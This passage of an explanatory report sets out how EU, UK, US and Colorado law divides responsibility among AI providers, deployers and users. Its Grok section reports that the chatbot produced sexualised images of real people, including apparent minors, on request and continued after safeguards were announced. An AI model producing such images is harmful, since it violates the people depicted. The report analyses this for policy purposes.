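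This exemption depends on the activity, so a self-employed translator is a deployer when using a chatbot for paying clients but a private user when writing a birthday message with it. Private users have no duty under the Act to check a chatbot's answer, although they may be responsible under other laws for what they do with it. The exemption also covers people who misuse AI at home, which matters for the EU's 2026 ban on systems that create fake nude images.

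Private users can still benefit from other parties' duties. If a bank uses a high-risk scoring system in a mortgage decision, it must tell the applicant, who is an affected person rather than a deployer.

### How a bank becomes a provider

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company and uses it under the company's name. The company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank puts its own name or trademark on the system, it becomes a provider under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. It remains the deployer because it still uses the system to assess its customers.

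As a provider, the bank must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system, show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and correct it if it does not. The software company is no longer the provider of that specific system, though it would remain the provider of the version it sells to other banks under its own name.

The bank could also become a provider without rebranding anything, for example by retraining the scoring model on its own customers' records. This would be a "substantial modification" if the original assessment had not foreseen the retraining and it affected the system's compliance with the Act. Retraining that the software company had planned for and assessed would not normally count.

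A change of purpose can have the same result. If the bank bought a general chatbot to sort letters and then used it to judge loan applications, the new use would make the system high-risk. The bank would become the provider even if it had not altered any software.

This rule is reasonable because the original provider assessed the system for a particular use and cannot be expected to answer for every use a customer invents. But the new provider may lack information it needs. A bank that has put its name on a scoring system may never have seen the training data, and would struggle to find out why the system gives some neighbourhoods low scores.

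The original provider must therefore cooperate with the new one. In 2026 the EU specified that this includes supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. It also added fines for failing to cooperate. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In the chatbot example, the bank could then have all the duties of a provider without any right to the supplier's help.

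For rebranding, the Act also lets the parties allocate the obligations differently by contract. For instance, the software company might agree to maintain the documentation. A large bank could insist on such a contract, but a small one may have little power to negotiate it.

The Parliament's change from "user" to "deployer" gave a bank no new duties, but the bank can take on a set of additional duties by putting a new name on a product.

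### What the EU changed in 2026

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) was the first major revision of the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Among other changes, it postponed the high-risk rules, simplified some requirements for smaller companies, added two bans and gave the Commission's AI Office more enforcement powers.

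It left Article 26 unchanged but altered other rules for deployers. They may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The new provision does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Deployers can also refer to an existing data protection assessment when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, instead of repeating its contents.

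The dispute over "AI literacy" was more directly about who should be responsible. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. The literacy duty in Article 4 covers all AI systems within the Act's scope, so it applies even to a restaurant that deploys a chatbot to give its opening hours. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how the Commission's plan differed from the Parliament's.

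| Text | Who has the main duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to give staff a sufficient level |
| Parliament's position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Support the AI literacy of their staff |
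| Final amendment, July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with help from the Commission and member states | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any person's level |

The Commission argued that a single obligation did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. Its proposal would have moved the legal duty from companies to public authorities. The final amendment keeps the duty on companies but weakens it. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed this result as a pragmatic adjustment. AI Campus works in AI education, so it has an interest in companies continuing to train their staff.

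The change from "ensure" to "support" is smaller than it sounds, because the original duty was already limited to what an organisation could reasonably do. But a regulator could previously ask whether staff knew enough, and now it has to focus on whether the organisation took suitable measures. A company could therefore comply even if some employees learned little from its course.

Both versions also cover contractors and others who operate AI on the organisation's behalf. Neither covers the restaurant's customers, so the duty has the same limit as the user training in OWASP's 2025 list.

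### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules for systems such as credit scoring were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council said the delays were needed mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

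The delay covers the main duties of both providers and deployers, so it does not shift responsibility from one to the other. Affected people must wait longer for the protections those duties provide. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses covered by the delay and warns companies against treating the revision as a general pause.

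Some systems may stay outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. The rules generally do not apply to the software company's credit-scoring system if the company puts it on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so a bank could keep using the old system without taking on the duties in Articles 26 and 27. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

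The exemption gives companies a reason to launch systems early and put off improvements. It may spare them an expensive reassessment of a product that works well, but it also protects old systems that nobody has checked against the new standards.

### Who pays for the harm

The AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce, but it does not give injured people a general right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill part of that gap. The directive would have made it easier to prove fault in some claims against providers and "users", a term it used because it borrowed its definitions from the AI Act proposal. The Commission withdrew the directive in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

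The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, remains in place. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Its central role is the "manufacturer", which can include the AI Act's "provider". An injured person generally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

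A deployer is not liable under this directive merely because it used a defective system. If a hospital's AI gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient may have a product claim against the manufacturer, while a claim against the hospital would depend on other law. A company can be liable as a manufacturer if it puts its name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. These rules resemble those in Article 25, though the legal tests are separate.

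The directive may not help the bank's rejected customer. It covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not discrimination alone or purely financial loss, such as the cost of being refused a loan. The bank could therefore be both a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the directive and still owe the customer nothing under either. The customer would need another basis for a claim, such as data protection or equality law.

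### Do deployers carry too much or too little?

Those who think deployers have too much responsibility cite compliance costs and deployers' limited control over the systems they use. The Commission used evidence of compliance costs for smaller companies to argue against a binding AI literacy duty. A town council that buys a system to assess benefit claims may be unable to inspect the model, yet it must anticipate how the system could harm residents. Its assessment will probably be poor if the provider gives it poor information.

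The case for giving deployers substantial duties is that they know where and how they use the system. Yesiltuna says they have a pivotal role in identifying risks that providers may have missed during development. The bank, for example, knows who applies for its loans and may notice that it is using the system on a group it was never tested on. If the bias comes from the model's original training data, the bank can detect the unfair results and stop using the system, but a lasting fix may require the software company.

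Critics who want more from deployers focus on the fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page presents the assessment as a way to protect those rights efficiently, and mentions banks and insurers. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine whether the assessment is adequate and argue that AI could affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies.

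Another weakness of the procedure is that deployers assess themselves. Article 27 requires them to notify the authority of the results, but they do not need its approval before they start using the system. An organisation that wants to use a system has an incentive to find the risks acceptable. Requiring approval for every system would reduce that problem but could overwhelm regulators and delay useful systems.

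*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for the public sector, so member states can require more rigorous checks. By contrast, it says, the EU has fully harmonised providers' duties so that AI products can move freely between countries. If this is right, a government that wants stronger protection can add duties for its own hospitals and welfare offices more easily than for the companies that sell them AI. Public deployers in some countries could then take on a growing share of the work, even where the provider is better able to fix the problem.

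## Nudification tools: from a user's misuse to a banned product

The two bans that the EU added to the AI Act in 2026 cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Journalists and legislators call the first kind nudification tools, or "nudifiers". A user gives the tool a photograph of a clothed person, perhaps a classmate or colleague, and gets back a realistic picture of that person naked or in a sexual pose. The person in the picture may never have used AI. In the amending law, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union describe such material as sexual violence and abuse, particularly against women, that can cause lasting psychological harm.

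Hardly anyone defends the person who uses a nudification tool, but people disagree about whether the company that supplied it has also done something wrong.

### Punishing people and removing pictures

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025, applies to the people who publish the pictures and the platforms that host them. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is a real photograph or an AI-made "digital forgery". Offenders can go to prison for up to two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. They had until May 2026 to set up a process for such requests.

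None of these duties falls on a company merely because its software made the image. The removal duty starts only after the image is published, and the victim usually has to find it and report it.

In the UK, sharing a fake nude of someone without their consent was already a crime. Since 6 February 2026, creating or requesting one has also been a crime, according to Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator. Prosecutors can now charge a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague, even if he shows it to nobody. The offence still applies to the user's conduct and does not cover the tool's supplier.

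Laws of this kind punish people who mean harm, so they work badly when nobody can identify the perpetrators, which is common in the AI Incident Database's deepfake entries.

### The Grok episode

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available as a separate service and inside X, the social media platform Musk also controls. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how, in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people by typing a few words. They used it to undress people, including children, and put them in sexualised positions. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the victims included celebrities and politicians, and users worked from ordinary photos posted online. DW reported that Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis in one ten-minute period.

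Estimates of the scale depend on what researchers counted. The research group AI Forensics studied a week of Grok's images from 25 December. Computer Weekly reports that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people presenting as women. According to Fortune (2026), 2% depicted someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. According to a news report on LexisNexis (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images of women and children within days. "Minimal attire" and "sexualised" can both include bikini pictures, which are not illegal everywhere, so these figures are not counts of crimes.

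X at first treated the episode as misuse by its users. Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". According to *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026), he was replying to a post that compared Grok to a pen, whose holder decides what gets written. X's safety account repeated the warning and said it would remove material, suspend accounts and work with the police. xAI sent Fortune an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that X had announced no change to Grok itself.

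The pen comparison presents the AI as a tool. In Epstein and colleagues' experiment on AI art, participants assigned more responsibility to the user when the AI was described that way. But a chatbot differs from a pen because its company can make it refuse requests, as X showed within two weeks.

X had earlier limited image generation to paying subscribers. It called this an extra layer of protection that would help hold accountable people who abused the tool. Rediff's *X blocks Grok from creating explicit images after complaints* (2026) reports part of this claim. The measure still relied on punishing users, who are easier to identify when they pay. The UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it an insult that Grok still allowed the practice for anyone willing to pay, according to nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

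On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW reported that the block applied to all users, including subscribers. X also promised to "geoblock" the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). A geoblock normally depends on where the user is, so it would not protect a woman in Britain from a user in a country with no such law.

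The changes partly worked. Reuters reporters wrote in an article on LexisNexis that Grok's public account no longer produced as many of the images, but that the chatbot still made them on request, even after the reporters warned it that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform.

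### What regulators expected of X

Regulators concentrated on what X had done before anyone typed a request. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation on 12 January and kept it open after X changed the product, to find out what had gone wrong. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) traces this duty to Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, so European law already required the largest platforms to do more than remove content.

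Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

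Ofcom had less power over Grok, the tool, than over X, the platform. The UK's Online Safety Act covers material that users share with each other. It mostly excludes images that a chatbot makes in a private exchange without searching the web, although a service that produces pornography must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. If a user made an image there and never shared it, Ofcom could not hold X or xAI responsible under the Act for its creation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a broader investigation into Grok's development and deployment.

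None of these three investigations had led to a published decision against X or xAI by early December 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see age-restricted pornography, and X fixed the fault. A breach could cost X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December. California's attorney general also began investigating xAI in January.

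### Whom the EU ban binds

The Parliament added the ban to the amendments the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the Grok episode. It adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. That vote covered the whole package, including the delays to the high-risk rules, so it does not measure support for the ban alone. The Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the ban would have exempted systems with effective safety measures against such images.

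Since 2 December 2026, the final law has prohibited "the placing on the market" of any AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits putting such a system into service or using it. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

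| Party | What the ban prohibits | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a tool intended to make such images | Supplying it in the EU | Tools for intimate images that reliably collect and prove the depicted person's consent |
| Provider of a general tool | Supplying it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate | Tools with reasonable and adequate safeguards |
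| Deployer | Using any system for the purpose of making such images, including by getting around its safeguards | Accidental results; lawful use of a poorly protected system |
| Private user | Nothing | All personal, non-professional use, though criminal law may apply |

The second row changes the most for companies like xAI. A provider can no longer defend itself by saying it never intended its tool for undressing people. If users can easily make the tool do this, the provider must show that it took reasonable steps to prevent it and that it corrects misuse it learns about.

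The EU's ban does not cover private users, whom earlier laws were written to punish. A teenager who uses a nudification tool at home on a classmate's photograph is a private user, not a deployer, though national criminal law still applies. The ban makes the supplier responsible too, without reducing the user's responsibility.

The ban also leaves out much of what made Grok notorious. It covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the law's introductory recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. The ban would therefore not cover many of the bikini pictures, even though X blocked them in January. It could cover pictures of people in transparent clothing, depending on what the clothing reveals.

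### From removal to design and testing

The recitals give examples of suitable safeguards. The table lists them beside the older remedies, with an interpretation of who would carry out each one.

| Stage | Measure | Where the duty comes from | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Clean the training data; train the model to refuse | EU ban | Model developer |
| Product design | Filter requests and images; restrict uses | EU ban | Application builder |
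| Everyday use | Detect abuse, accept reports and close loopholes | EU ban | Application builder |
| After publication | Remove the picture on request | Take It Down Act | Platform |
| After the harm | Prosecute whoever made or shared the picture | Criminal law | Police and courts |

Any company could have taken the measures in the first three rows before the new ban. Under the ban, a company can be punished for not taking them, but the recitals list them as possibilities, so a provider can choose others that work as well.

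The duty to act falls on whoever supplies the system, which may not be the company that trained the model. If a small firm builds a nudification site on another company's image model, the firm is the provider of the site. The model developer is the one that could clean the training data, but it may have no duty under the ban if it supplied only the model, because the ban applies to AI systems.

Platforms are also moving from removing illegal intimate images and deepfakes towards stopping them from spreading. Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to do this.

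### Laws on supply outside the EU

In January 2026, the UK government said it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to create an offence of supplying tools designed to make non-consensual intimate images. The bill already contained an offence for tools made to generate child sexual abuse images. "Designed to" is narrower than the EU's wording and might not cover a general chatbot with weak safeguards.

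California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, uses civil law. It lets victims sue people who run services whose main purpose is making sexual deepfakes, as well as companies that knowingly keep providing those services with what they need to operate, such as hosting or payments. This puts pressure on companies that neither build nor run the AI but could cut off a nudification site's income.

### Early evidence

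NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the day its ban took effect. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the research from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Together, the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU.

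One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the finding does show that most of these operators did not withdraw in advance, although the amending law had been in force since July. The October visits came before the ban applied, so they are a baseline. If visits from the EU fell over the following months while visits from elsewhere held steady, that would be better evidence that the ban works.

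The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. An app store that lists another company's nudifier does not clearly "place on the market" or "use" the system, so regulators may have to rely on other laws to make the store act.

The best evidence that design changes help comes from Grok. After X blocked the edits, Reuters saw far fewer images from the public account. X made that change amid public anger and several investigations, nearly eleven months before the EU ban applied, so the drop is evidence for safeguards in the product but not for the ban.

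### Objections to the ban

Companies that offer general image tools may refuse lawful requests to avoid a fine. To limit this, the recitals state that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images. They also exclude cartoonish pictures and nudes of unidentifiable people, and allow some medical uses and virtual clothes fitting. These exceptions reduce the legal risk, but a filter cannot easily detect whether a person consented to a picture, so a cautious company will probably block more than the law requires.

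Open models present a harder problem because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot monitor how people use the copies, take them back, or stop users from removing the safeguards. Under the law, these limits affect which corrections count as reasonable, and the rule for general tools does not apply if making the images requires "significant technical modification". Someone who turns an open model into a public nudification site becomes a provider and is subject to the ban, but someone who adapts one at home for private use is not. It is unclear whether installing a small add-on that restores a blocked ability would count as significant modification.

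The safeguard standard is vague. The binding text requires measures that "reliably prevent" the images, while a recital allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A provider whose filter fails once in ten thousand attempts cannot tell from this wording whether it complies. The argument for the wording is that it refers to the state of the art, so the standard can rise as methods improve, whereas a company could satisfy a fixed list of filters and then ignore new ways users find around them. Given the size of the fines, some guidance on acceptable failure rates would still help smaller providers.

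Testing safeguards against child abuse material could produce an illegal image if the safeguards fail. The law permits such tests where national law recognises a defence for them. A provider's ability to check its own product may therefore differ between EU countries.

Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are the best response when regulators could enforce existing ones more vigorously. That criticism is strong for X, because the Commission could already investigate how the company had assessed Grok's risks and had not finished doing so after ten months. It is weaker for small nudification sites, because the DSA requires only very large services to assess such risks. Regulators now have a rule aimed at those sites, but they need staff to find and pursue the operators. In Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, the office that coordinates enforcement of the AI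 Act was five months old when the ban took effect.

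## Colorado: from "high-risk AI" to "automated decision-making technology"

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law against discrimination by AI systems. The state repealed it in May 2026, before any of its duties applied. The replacement law uses the term "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk AI" and omits most of the duties to prevent discrimination. Both laws divide responsibility between developers and deployers, much as the EU's AI Act does between providers and deployers.

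### The 2024 law on "high-risk" systems

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision about someone or are a substantial factor in it. Such a decision could concern a job, a loan, housing, insurance, education, health care, legal services or an essential government service. The category depended on a system's use rather than its capability, so even a crude system was high-risk if it helped decide who got a mortgage.

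The law was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. According to the summary in Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that met specified requirements, such as giving deployers information about the system, benefited from a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The developer's duty covered only uses it had intended and contracted for, so any other use by a customer was already mainly the customer's responsibility.

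Deployers had more to do. They had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment for each system at least once a year, and tell the attorney general if they discovered discrimination. Those with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, including using the system as the developer intended.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law but objected in a letter to legislators that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He asked them to improve it before it took effect.

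### How the replacement came about

In May 2025 the law's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, gave up on a bill to narrow it. Legislators tried again in a special session that August but could not agree on how much responsibility to place on developers. They only postponed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024). Polis turned to a working group and released draft language for a new law in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the draft made the developer liable for discriminatory results if the deployer used the tool as designed. The deployer would be liable instead if it modified the tool or used it in a way the developer had not intended.

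The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on 14 May, includes a version of that principle. Rodriguez was again a sponsor, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad bipartisan support. The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

### What counts as "covered" technology

Automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The definition does not mention AI, so a program that adds up points for each year of an applicant's experience could qualify. However, the law excludes calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

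The duties apply only to "covered" ADMT, meaning ADMT used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Under the 2024 law, the output only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. A recruiter who saw a low score but would have rejected the applicant anyway therefore has a better argument under the new law that the duties don't apply. The new law also removes legal services from the list of consequential decisions.

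The law excludes a general chatbot if its acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in a consequential decision and it is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for such decisions. It is unclear whether "a person" includes the customer. If it does, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to score job applications brings it back within the law and becomes a deployer. If it means only the supplier, a clause in the supplier's policy could keep the chatbot outside the law even when employers ignore the clause.

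Some organisations are exempt from much of the law. Most health-care providers need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology, except when they make decisions about employment or financial assistance. Their exemption does not cover the section on liability, so a court could still divide fault between a hospital and its supplier. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms generally count as compliant.

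### What developers and deployers must do

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Nobody under this law; other anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Run a risk programme and assess impacts | Deployers | Nobody |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Nobody |
| Document the system for its deployers | Developers | Developers |
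| Tell people in advance that the system is in use | Deployers | Deployers; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain an adverse decision | Deployers, including the main reasons | Deployers, within 30 days, including the technology's role |
| Let people correct inaccurate data | Deployers | Deployers |
| Offer human review | Deployers, if technically feasible | Deployers, as far as commercially reasonable |

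The law firm Davis Polk lists the omitted duties in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) and calls them some of the old law's most controversial elements. The Chambers legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the remaining regime as more procedural.

A developer must tell deployers what the technology is for, which uses the developer knows are harmful, what kinds of data it used for training, and what the known limitations are. It must also explain how to monitor the technology and conduct human review. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or otherwise supplied the technology to influence consequential decisions. The law does not require the developer to test for discrimination, and the duty to disclose known limitations does not cover those the developer never looked for.

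A person who receives an adverse decision can ask for the names of the technology and its developer. An applicant who dealt only with an employer may then learn that another company was involved. But the deployer only has to pass on what the developer supplied, and it may withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so.

Under the definition of human review, the reviewer must have authority to change the decision, receive training, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". These requirements reduce the risk that an employee becomes the moral crumple zone Elish described. But the duty to provide review is limited to what is "commercially reasonable", so an employer that rejects 10,000 applicants a month could argue that it cannot afford to review many of them.

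Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If the attorney general considers a violation correctable, the company usually has 60 days to correct it, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This 60-day rule expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The office would need other staff to investigate many companies.

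### Who pays for unlawful discrimination

The 2026 law gives a rejected applicant no new right to sue over a missing notice or explanation. The applicant can still bring a discrimination claim under existing law, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. Under the new law, a developer as well as a deployer may be liable in such a case, and the court must divide fault between them "based on their relative fault for the violation".

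Joint and several liability would instead let an injured person collect the full damages from any one of the parties at fault, who would then have to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%. Under that rule, the applicant could collect all $100,000 from the employer. If liability is divided by fault, the employer owes $70,000 and the developer owes $30,000, so the applicant loses the $30,000 if the developer is bankrupt.

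The 2024 law had no provision for joint and several liability, so the new rule does not replace one. The 2024 law gave enforcement to the attorney general and did not say how private damages should be divided. The August 2025 bill, as introduced, would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, but legislators removed everything from it except the delay. The 2026 law does not create joint and several liability either, though it leaves intact any that existing law permits.

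A developer is liable under the new section only if the technology materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". If a salesperson promotes a use that the manual forbids, the developer could share the fault, because the list uses "or" and, on a natural reading, the developer "marketed" that use.

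Companies often use contracts to move such costs. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses, so a powerful supplier might make its customers pay for the supplier's mistakes. The new law voids clauses that protect a developer or deployer from damages for its own part in unlawful discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says companies should therefore review their AI contracts immediately.

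As an exception, a customer can promise to cover the developer's losses if the customer used the technology in an unintended way and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Both parties may also buy insurance.

This arrangement gives the developer a reason to describe the product's purpose narrowly, since the customer bears the risk of every use it leaves out. Competition may limit that, because a tool with many exclusions is harder to sell. The developer's protection from liability for unintended uses does not expressly depend on having supplied the documentation, though the exception for indemnity clauses does. A developer that never explained what its tool was for might therefore still claim the protection, and the outcome would depend on its advertising, contracts and product settings.

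### A hotel rejects an applicant

Suppose a hotel buys a screening tool that scores recorded answers to spoken questions. The developer sells it for hiring call-centre staff and warns in the documentation against using it for jobs that do not depend on speech. The hotel uses it to hire kitchen cleaners anyway. It rejects an applicant with a stammer who got a low score, and a court later finds that the rejection was unlawful disability discrimination.

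| Question | 2024 law, had it taken effect | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer owe? | Reasonable care over intended uses; documentation | Documentation |
| What did the hotel owe before the decision? | Reasonable care, a risk programme, an impact assessment and notice | Notice |
| What did the hotel owe afterwards? | Reasons, correction, an appeal and a report to the attorney general if it discovered the discrimination | An explanation within 30 days, correction and human review as far as commercially reasonable |
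| Who could enforce these duties? | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Who would pay the applicant? | Probably the hotel, under existing anti-discrimination law | The hotel, under the same law |

The hotel is probably liable under both the old law and the new one, and the developer has a strong defence under both. The new law makes this result more certain because it expressly protects a developer whose customer uses the product in an unintended way. It assigns the applicant a share of the fault only if existing law already would, so the hotel could not use this section of the law to blame the applicant for not requesting an alternative to the spoken questions.

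The larger difference is in what the hotel has to do before the decision. An impact assessment would have required the hotel to write down why it was scoring speech for a kitchen job. A careless employer might have filled in the form without noticing the problem, but it would at least have had a chance to notice. Under the 2026 law, the hotel could reject the applicant and still meet its duties under that law if it posted a notice beforehand, sent a clear explanation on time and offered a proper review, although it would still have broken the anti-discrimination law.

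If the hotel had used the tool to hire telephone receptionists, as the developer intended, a court could assign part of the fault to the developer. Splitting the fault could help the hotel more than the applicant, who would have to collect from two companies. But the applicant would benefit if the hotel had closed and the developer could still pay its share.

Using the tool for kitchen jobs also does not make the hotel a developer, because the hotel does not change the software or supply it to anyone else.

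### Business groups and consumer advocates

Technology companies had warned that the 2024 law would drive businesses out of Colorado, according to the law firm Taft in *Colorado Act Legislation*. Taft says the new law came from several years of negotiation between these critics and groups that wanted more regulation to protect consumers. A company cannot escape the state's anti-discrimination law in the same way, because that law applies to employers whether or not they use software. The objection was strongest against the costs the 2024 law added for companies whose systems never discriminated.

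Legislators left many details to the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. They wrote that what an explanation should contain might vary between fields such as lending and education, but that people should receive "meaningful and understandable information". The Colorado Department of Law's first draft of the rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), is dated 11 August and also covers a law on chatbots. The law firm Seyfarth warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the draft would create more work than the two laws suggest.

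The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed some of the revisions on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce but objected to others and to the timetable. The department had said that Weiser would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that this promise would not bind later enforcement decisions. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules and for an estimate of compliance costs.

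The Chamber also wants the department to narrow a presumption about when technology materially influences a decision. Such a presumption matters because an employer knows how its recruiters used a score, while an applicant can only guess. It requires the employer to show that the score made no difference. Without it, some employers may decide for themselves that the law does not apply to them.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay argued for stronger rules. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October. Technology and banking groups at the same hearing complained about the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The rules cannot fully satisfy the three advocacy groups, because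 the attorney general can clarify what a notice must contain but cannot restore the duty of reasonable care.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page invited comments until the end of the hearing. By early December there was no sign that the office had adopted final rules.

### xAI's challenge

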